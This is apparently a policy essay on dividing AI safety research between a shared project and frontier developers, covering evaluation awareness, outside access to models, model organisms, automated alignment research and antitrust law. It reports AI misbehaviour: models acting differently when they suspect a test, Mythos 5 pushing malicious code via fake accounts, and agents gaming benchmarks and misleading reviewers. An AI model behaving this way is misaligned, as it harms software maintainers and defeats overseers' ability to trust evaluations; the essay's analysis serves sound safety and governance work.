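Even the second claim is becoming harder to check. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

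The evidence so far suggests that suspecting a test often changes a model's behaviour, though it does not have to. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. At that time the rate of awareness ranged from 1–2% in an older Anthropic model to 20.6% in experimental models. Those rates come from different tests than the 96% figure, so they do not form a trend with it.

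A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, the evaluators will measure

0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.68%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, the true rate there is

0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.55%,

almost seven times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more exact estimate of the wrong number.

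If a model may recognise that it is being tested, researchers can try to make the test more realistic, or they can look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) gives this awareness as a reason for outside evaluators to have white-box access. If a researcher can find the internal activity that corresponds to suspicion, she can suppress it, repeat the test and compare the results. This works even when the model doesn't mention its suspicion in its reasoning. However, suppressing one pattern may disturb others and cause errors that look like misbehaviour.

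Anthropic already does part of this work on its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews records of the company's automated tests, and a judge then scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of records reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. This measure is stricter than the UK Institute's, which may partly explain why the figure is lower. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders cannot make that estimate without comparable access.

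Evaluators should not excuse bad behaviour just because a model says it thought the situation was unreal. After the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. So when a model claims to have recognised a test, it may be honestly mistaken or offering a convenient justification, and its written reasoning alone may not show which.

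### Deep access without handing over the weights

A developer can let outsiders study a model closely and still keep the only copy. The simplest way is to have researchers use the company's computers in a room on its premises, with a reviewer checking whatever they want to take away. METR's six days at OpenAI were a pilot of roughly this arrangement, although the investigators studied records and never needed the weights. The visits worked well enough for METR to revise its findings twice as more data arrived. But a room holds few people, and a developer can end a visit at any time.

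A second method is an interface that runs a researcher's code beside the model. She writes her analysis, tests it on an open-weight model and sends it to the developer, whose computers run it on the target model and return only the results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call this "de facto white-box" access, because the researcher can study the model's internal workings without being able to copy its parameters. A shared project in one country could use this method to study models held in several other countries.

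How safe this is depends largely on how much data leaves the developer's computers. A thief could copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the interface lets out only 10 megabytes a day, the same theft would take almost 550 years. But a description of the model's design might fit into a few kilobytes, so a limit on volume protects the weights much better than trade secrets. Someone would still have to review the code and its results, and the reviewer would learn which weaknesses the researcher was looking for.

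Evaluators, like developers, need to keep some information secret. A developer that sees a test's questions can train its next model to pass, and a software flaw bought for $100,000 is no longer useful as a test once it becomes known. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets, and consider cryptography and secure hardware as ways to do it.

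Secure hardware can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Its chips keep data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program and on what it may output. The chip then produces a signed statement of which program it is running, and both sides check this statement before they send in the weights and the test questions. Only the agreed result, such as a score, comes out. Purely cryptographic methods require less trust in the chip's manufacturer, but they are far slower for large models.

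This arrangement suits a fixed test better than open-ended research, where each experiment depends on the last result and both sides would have to approve a new program every time. It also does not prove that the developer supplied the right model. To let the evaluator check this, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The evaluator could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use.

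Training data and methods are harder to protect in this way, because a researcher usually has to read them to judge them. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could examine this material and publish only the conclusion. Readers could not check the evidence, so they would have to trust the reviewer. Apollo admits that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider can, but argues that outside evaluators can build up expertise on scheming and use it at several companies. This would work only if such reviews became routine and did not depend on a single cooperative developer.

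## Which research to do jointly and which to leave to the companies

Developers won't grant the deepest access for every purpose, so a shared project should choose research in which it can do more than the companies would do alone. Six criteria help with that choice:

- Access: can researchers do the work on public or open-weight models, or do they need a developer's unreleased ones?
- Dependence on training: do the results depend on how a particular developer trains its models?
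- Spillover: how much would the results help people other than the developer that paid for them?
- Dual-use danger: could the results help someone build a more dangerous model or get past a safeguard?
- Independence: would outsiders have good reason to doubt the results if a developer produced them about its own product?
- Comparison: would the results be worth more if researchers studied several developers' models in the same way?

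Research that needs unreleased models or knowledge of one company's training tends to suit in-house work, while research that has large spillovers, or needs independence or comparison, tends to suit joint work. Dual-use danger is a reason to involve few people, whether they work at a company or in a secure part of the project. These criteria can't be combined into a single score, because their importance varies with the research. Independence may matter most when the question is whether a model is safe to release, but it hardly matters for a method that makes training more reliable.

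### The division Ho and colleagues suggested

Ho and colleagues divided the work solely by the kind of model access it requires. In their division, an API would be enough for developing evaluations and red-teaming methods, while interpretability research would need a model's weights, though perhaps not the newest model's.

The claim about evaluations still holds for developing a test, but using one to judge a model takes more access and information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning. A developer could supply both through a special API. But evaluators must also assess whether the safeguards work, and for that they need to know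 which dangerous topics were in the training data and which areas the safety training covered. An API doesn't provide that information, and evaluators can't use it to determine whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

There is good evidence that researchers can invent interpretability methods without the newest closed models. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, in models with up to trillions of weights, though he calls this a working hypothesis (Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier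 trained on labelled examples. Methods also move easily between companies and the public. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of an Anthropic technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The new version includes an idea from a post on the forum LessWrong, and its code is public, with a demonstration on an open Chinese model.

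Researchers still have to study a particular model directly to make findings about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses one copy of a model, trained to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy, trained to rebuild the activity from the description. The better the second copy does, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Because both parts start as copies of the model under study, building the tool for a closed model requires its weights. The team released its code and ready-made versions for popular open models, so outsiders can improve the method, but they can't use these to check Opus.

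So both claims hold for inventing a method but not for using it to judge a frontier model. This distinction matters more than the one between evaluations and interpretability.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards studying current models. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One main reason was that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other main reason was the growing need to investigate incidents, which often requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Only someone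 with the model's weights and the incident records can do that work.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier. The long-term research that both teams have cut back would suit a shared project, because it can use open models, takes years to produce results and would help every developer. But if the companies cut it back because it was failing, it might fail with public money too. Cammarata thinks the field gave up too early after misreading its main evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. A shared project could test that claim on several large open models before committing to a long programme.

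### Whether results carry over to frontier models

Joint work on open models is useful for frontier safety only if the results carry over. The gap in size has narrowed. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, released an open-weight model in July 2026 with 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion for each token. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), its initial training covered 45 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active weight and token, that took

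6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

or about a ninetieth of the 10^27 assumed earlier for a frontier model. A shared project can therefore study a very large model without anyone's permission, but probably not one trained on a frontier scale.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest recent test of transfer. AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five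 safety benchmarks without reducing its general ability, and there was a further benchmark that they could not see.

On all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held when the researchers applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but the largest model the agents worked on in these experiments had 7 billion weights, so the larger models had at most about 33 billion.

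In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. So the search procedure works on a model close to the frontier. But Sonnet ran a new search on that checkpoint, so the result does not show that a fix found on a tiny model would have worked on the larger one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

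Later training can undo such a fix. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) worked with an open model of 32 billion weights that had learned to follow a written specification. More fine-tuning on harmless material could erase the learned behaviour while leaving the model's general ability intact. An outsider who doesn't know what a developer does after alignment training therefore cannot tell whether a published method will last. More encouragingly, a lesson from small experimental models did carry over. Mixing in the model's own answers preserved most of the general ability that alignment training would otherwise have damaged.

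Small models can also produce a convincing result for the wrong reason. De la Fuente and Conmy taught a model with 4 billion weights to put its answers to maths questions in a box, and it then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. Stating the rule in each training example raised this to 94.5%, which suggests that models generalise better when they learn the reason for a behaviour. But a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why. A shared project should pay for such controls before recommending a method to developers.

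Measurements carry over from one model to another less well than methods do. Taylor and colleagues found that newer models are harder to monitor, so a reassuring figure from last year's model may be wrong for this year's. A position paper, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), proposes that developers release small versions of their frontier models for outsiders to study. Some of its evidence that findings from small models transfer to larger ones is scores on general knowledge tests and TruthfulQA, which mostly follow capability and so reveal little about alignment. The proposal is still attractive because a small model from the same developer would share more of the frontier model's training than an unrelated open model does.

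### Research a shared project should lead

Shared evaluations and the science of measurement are the strongest candidates for joint research. Everyone can use a good test, its results are most informative when it has been run on several developers' models, and a company has an obvious interest in its own score.

The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the value of having more than one organisation investigate. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI and Anthropic investigated separately. Because Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI could also test other companies' models, they established that the problem was not confined to Anthropic's. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved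 training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If only one of them had investigated, the public might have taken its explanation as settled.

However, the incident happened during an outside evaluation, so it is also evidence against handing dangerous tests to a shared body. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. By then it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests and reassessed how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If one project ran all the dangerous outside tests, a similar pause would leave every developer without them. The project should therefore lead on test design and comparison, while at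 least one other organisation stays able to run the dangerous tests.

For interpretability, the project should lead on new methods and basic science, and the companies should apply those methods to their latest models with outsiders present. One objection is that companies already publish many of the best methods, so the project would mostly repeat their work. This objection has been weaker since the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their priorities, and the companies could stop publishing at any time.

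Theory should have joint funding because it needs little compute and no frontier model, and its theorems are equally useful to all developers. Whether theorists need a joint laboratory is less clear, since grants like those of the UK's Alignment Project can pay them where they already work. One risk is that they may spend years on idealised systems that have little in common with the models companies build. A few desks for theorists at the project and regular contact with experimenters would be a cheap precaution against this.

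Researchers also train small models to show a particular failure, such as hiding a bias. They call these "model organisms," after the flies and mice that biologists study. Because the researchers know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a detection method finds it. Such models are cheap and usually harmless, and many teams can use the same ones, so a shared project should build and maintain them.

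The main objection is that a flaw put in on purpose may not resemble one that arises naturally. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 80 existing models, each with a hidden decision rule, with versions retrained by another method to follow the same rules. The originals kept 85.7% of the base model's score for conversation but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Retraining significantly improved both. In a second set of 19 models, a common technique for reading internal activity worked better on the models that had kept more of their general ability. A researcher who tested the technique only on damaged models could wrongly conclude that it was useless.

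This supports common quality checks more than it counts against model organisms. All eleven earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured whether the model showed the intended failure, but none fully reported its general conversational ability. Wang and colleagues propose also checking a model's knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and internal activity. A shared project could require all these checks before adding a model to its collection.

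### Research the companies should lead

Companies should lead on training methods for alignment. A method's results depend on the data, the order of the training stages and everything the developer does afterwards, and outsiders seldom know all of these details. The dual-use problem is also serious for this research.

The case for more joint work rests on the companies with no serious safety team. They are unlikely to invent good alignment methods, and they would gain more from a free, well-tested recipe than Anthropic or OpenAI would. The ten-failure study shows that researchers can find useful candidate methods on small open models. A shared project should therefore publish a tested basic recipe, with the training data and known side effects, and leave developers to adapt it to their own models.

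Safeguards against misuse should also stay mainly with the companies, because they control who can use a model and see the attacks as they happen. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme together, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declared the goal met in October, after the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons safeguards since April. If that is right, recruiting large numbers of outsiders with ordinary access is no longer the best way to find weaknesses in these safeguards. But Anthropic judged its own result, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

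A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on its competitors, so a company that keeps it secret leaves others exposed. A small secure group could share details of these attacks with developers and publish them once everyone affected had a fix.

Open-weight models are an exception, because no company can filter what people do with them after release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safe open-weight models as public goods. The topics the lab suggests for its research grants include safeguards that survive later fine-tuning, better ways to find hazardous training data, and estimates of the harm a determined attacker could do with a released model. All three suit a joint project. So does testing "unlearning" methods, because the results matter to any developer who relies on them. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide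 hazardous knowledge from a model's answers instead of removing it.

Each company has to monitor its own agents, because the monitoring software must run inside its systems and be able to stop an action at once. After OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face attack, outsiders have reason to doubt a company's account of how well its monitoring works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check Anthropic's figures, but nobody can compare the figures with a competitor's unless both companies measure the same thing. Defining common measures would be a good task for the joint project.

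Protecting model weights is the weakest candidate for joint work, because details of a company's defences would be much more useful to thieves than to science. Still, a stolen model can harm people everywhere, and a small developer may not be able to afford protection against a foreign intelligence service. National security agencies can help each company separately, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI after its incident, without collecting every company's security plans in one place. Joint research should concentrate on tools that can safely be public, such as secure hardware, which the project would need anyway for its own access to models.

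| Type of research | Who should lead | Main reason | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluations and measurement | Shared project | Independence and comparison | Outside tests can themselves cause harm |
| Interpretability | Project for methods, companies for current models | Methods carry over, findings about one model do not | Companies already publish good methods |
| Theory | Joint funding, mostly through grants | Useful to everyone, needs no frontier model | It may have little to do with real models |
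| Small models built to show a failure | Shared project | Cheap and reusable, with known flaws | Artificial flaws can mislead |
| Training methods for alignment | Companies | Results depend on the whole training process | Careless developers need shared methods most |
| Safeguards against misuse | Companies, except for open-weight models | Secrecy and control over users | The same attack may work on several models |
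| Monitoring of a company's own agents | Companies, with outside checks | The monitor must run inside the company | Companies have missed clear warnings |
| Security of weights | Companies, with government help | Details would help thieves | One theft can harm everyone |

### A test developed jointly and run in-house

Several of these verdicts require developing a method in the open and then using it on a model that outsiders cannot take a copy of. For example, a joint team might want to find out whether models hide their failures, such as by reporting that software passed a test it had failed.

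The team would start with open models of several sizes. It would train 50 copies to hide failures and leave another 50 honest, then check that the flawed copies are otherwise normal, as Wang and colleagues recommend. At the earlier price of $9 to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights, even 100 copies would cost about $900, so most of the expense would be staff time. The team would then develop a test that combines the models' reports with a detector for their internal activity. If the test flags 45 of the 50 flawed copies and one of the 50 honest ones, it has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

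Before any developer runs the test, the team fixes the scoring rules and the number of runs and deposits a copy that nobody can change. Chen and colleagues similarly required their AI agents to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results. The joint team also keeps some of the questions secret.

The developer's engineers then adapt the detector to their own frontier model, since its internal activity will differ from that of the open models. They also train the same flaw into a separate copy of their model. Without this copy, nobody would know whether a clean result meant the model was honest or the test had stopped working.

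The difference can be large. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that the frontier model hides failures. If the test would still catch 90% of flawed models, a clean result reduces that chance to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 2.5%.

If the test would catch only 30%, the chance is still 15%. Engineers can use flawed copies to judge which of these cases is closer, though the result will probably be too favourable, because deliberately training a narrow behaviour into a model can leave traces that a natural flaw would not.

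Next, embedded assessors check the developer's work. They confirm that the model under test has the same fingerprint as the one the company is using, then rescore a random sample of the runs. If the developer had altered 5% of 2,000 runs, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered run. A sample would not reveal deleted runs, so the assessors also need the complete record of jobs on the company's computers, as METR learned when OpenAI first sent it a selection.

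The public would get the score, the detection rate on the flawed copies and the number of runs that the assessors checked. The joint team would get the developer's notes on where the test failed, because it needs them to improve the next version. The weights and training data would never leave the company. This arrangement is slower than an ordinary in-house test, and a developer could still refuse to act on a bad result. But it lets the joint team do the work that is possible with open models and leaves the company the work that only it can do.

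### How AI agents change the division

AI agents have made some safety research very cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working the maximum of eight hours.

The 28 human researchers in the study averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. They proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because they could learn from each attempt and the humans could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of 2 points in their scores, the top score would be about 5 points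 above average by chance. Even so, the agents did as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human's idea.

As ideas for new methods become easier to produce, good tests become the scarce resource. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find methods that worked more generally. The project should therefore spend more on varied tests, especially hidden ones that agents cannot optimise against. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. A shared project could supply the benchmarks and leave much of the search to the companies.

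Work on training methods would then shift even further towards the developers, who can use their best agents before release and apply them to unfinished models that nobody else has. A shared project limited to public agents and open models would usually lag behind.

Checking the agents' work is a much better task for the project. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of the cheating affected the methods the study reported, but the researchers point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

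Honest agents can also be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. The risk is greatest where no benchmark can settle the question and the result depends on judgment. In such cases, the project should repeat important studies with human experts and with agents from at least two developers, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

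Automation may eventually also increase the need for pooled compute. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many such runs to measure them. Chen and colleagues' agents also tended to try the same methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. When the researchers made agents propose more unusual methods, the winning method did much better in the power-seeking audit but worse in the sycophancy audit. A shared project could pay for long experiments and unusual approaches that a company under pressure to release its next model would probably skip.

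## Joint safety work between competing companies, and competition law

Many tasks that suit a shared project would require competing developers to exchange tests, findings or even models. Some developers already do a little of this without a common institution, but their lawyers worry about how much more of it competition law allows.

### What competitors already do together

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that each had run its internal safety tests on the other's public models. One purpose was to show that frontier developers could work together on safety, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper by the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead. A developer tends to test for failures that its own staff expect, so a competitor's tests may catch something they missed.

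Felstead considers it a weakness that the exercise left out unreleased models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack in 2026 was for internal research only, so an exchange on these terms would have missed it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the suggestion that antitrust worries may discourage companies from testing each other's unreleased models. Trade secrecy may be just as good an explanation, since a competitor that tests an unreleased model learns what it can do and may guess when it will be released.

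Exchanges between pairs of companies also get harder to manage as more join. If five developers all tested one another, they would need ten agreements and 20 rounds of testing, and the results would be hard to compare because each company would use its own tests. A shared project could run one set of tests on all five companies' models in five rounds.

The companies' main permanent channel for joint safety work is the Frontier ModelForum, the association that runs the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. Smaller developers, which often have the least safety research of their own, therefore depend on what the Forum publishes.

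In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Felstead found very few public details of how it works. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as biological risk, outside assessments and the security of AI agents. Any developer can use this general guidance, but outsiders have little information about how many warnings the members send each other or how often a warning leads to a fix.

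Researchers from different companies also write papers together. In 2025, staff at several developers published one on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The Forum issued a brief on the same subject in January 2026. Joint papers can show that experts at competing companies agree about a danger, but they don't oblige any company to train its next model differently.

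### The call for a slowdown and the planned standards body

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging developers to slow work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He also asked for an exemption from the usual limits on cooperation between competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

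Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). President Trump dismissed the warnings as hoaxes, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called such predictions irresponsible.

Three days after the essay, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

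The three companies were working on an idea that Hassabis had proposed in July. He wanted an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would test the most powerful AI systems before release, and the industry would pay most of the cost, including the compute. That month, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on something similar. They reached no agreement, as a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies decided to go ahead without government oversight.

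As of late September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and no other companies were known to be involved. Its rules would cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors qualify, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The three companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It was not yet clear what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

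The Standards Authority would set standards, not do research, so someone else would still have to invent the tests and find out whether they worked. A shared safety project could do that research and offer the results to the Authority, governments, and developers that belonged to neither the Authority nor the project. Hassabis's version would have needed more scientists and compute of its own because it would have tested the models itself.

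Critics object mainly to who would be in control. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs safeguards but disputes who should write them. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Gomez's objection would also apply to a shared research project if its largest members could choose tests that suited their own models. Publishing the tests and admitting smaller developers on affordable terms would partly address this objection.

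### What US competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The ban applies only to agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own, even under public pressure, is unlikely to break the law.

If there is an agreement, courts usually judge it in one of two ways. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

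Good intentions are no defense when an agreement is illegal per se. Two developers could not agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they spent the extra revenue on safety research. Nor could they agree that one would sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers. Members of a shared project could, however, decide that one company's staff would study deception while another's studied biological risk, as long as neither company promised to stay out of the other's markets.

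The project's finances would also need some care. SEMATECH charged its members a percentage of their sales. If AI developers funded the project the same way, an independent accountant could collect their sales figures so that members never saw each other's.

The US Department of Justice can bring criminal and civil cases, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring only civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times the actual damages. A company therefore still faces legal risk even if federal officials signal their approval.

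### How the law treats joint research

Congress passed a law in 1984 to reassure companies that wanted to do research together, and later extended it to joint production. The current version, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, does not exempt joint research from antitrust law. It offers three protections:

- courts must judge a contract for a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and cannot treat it as illegal per se
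- a venture that has notified the Justice Department and the FTC can limit any damages to the actual harm
- a venture that wins a damages case may recover its legal costs

If a court found that a joint venture had caused $100 million of harm, its members would normally owe $300 million, or $100 million if they had notified the authorities.

The Act covers experiments, theoretical analysis, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It also allows the members to set up common facilities. It does not cover agreements that restrict how a member sells or distributes its products, or that divide a market. Members can exchange information about costs, sales or prices only if the venture reasonably requires it.

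Felstead concludes that joint work on red-teaming methods or technical benchmarks would probably qualify. Just Security gives a less hopeful assessment, because the protection depends on a formal contract and AI researchers often need to cooperate at short notice, for example to warn a competitor the same day. The two views are about different kinds of cooperation. A shared safety project would have a written agreement, a budget and a research programme lasting years, so it would fit the Act much better than the informal cooperation developers have tried so far.

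Even under the rule of reason, the members could lose. A court might ask whether the project had weakened competition in research, for example by leading members to close their own safety teams. A cap on members' in-house research would increase this risk, and a required minimum would reduce it.

Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One applied to partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another applied to research if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration could serve as close substitutes. Including every frontier developer would make a project's research most useful, but the project would struggle to meet either test. Falling outside the safety zones did not make a collaboration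 illegal, but it left members less certain of their legal position.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. ProMarket reports that they began a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. CEI, a free-market policy group, and RAND, a research organisation, were among those that asked for guidance on AI safety. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks by early August.

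Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would probably respond to their plan. These letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, but the founders of a shared project could request one while still negotiating over money and buildings.

### Sharing a test

If three developers jointly write a test of whether a model hides its failures, and each runs it on its own models, they are doing ordinary joint research. They still compete on price, features and release dates, and a better test probably makes their products more reliable. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would have little harm to competition to weigh against the benefits.

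The risk rises if the companies exchange launch dates along with the scores. It rises further if they agree not to sell models that score below a certain level, because the agreement limits what they can supply and might shut out a small competitor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A shared project should therefore publish its tests and let regulators or each developer set the pass marks.

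Unreleased models need more care, because even a test score can reveal how strong a competitor's next product will be. The project's staff could run the tests and give each developer the detailed results for its own models only. They could publish a comparison of the models once they were on sale.

### Sharing a finding about a flaw

Suppose one developer discovers a jailbreak that also works on two competitors' models and sends them a technical description of the attack. The description contains nothing about prices or product plans, and all three companies' customers benefit if the competitors fix the flaw. This exchange is probably also legal under current law.

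Companies once had similar doubts about warning each other of computer attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Their policy statement left some uncertainty because it did not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In December 2015 Congress added a legal exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The exemption might cover information about some attacks on AI models, but probably not a discovery that a model resists being shut down. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, describes this as a gap in the law because "no equivalent protection exists for AI threat-sharing".

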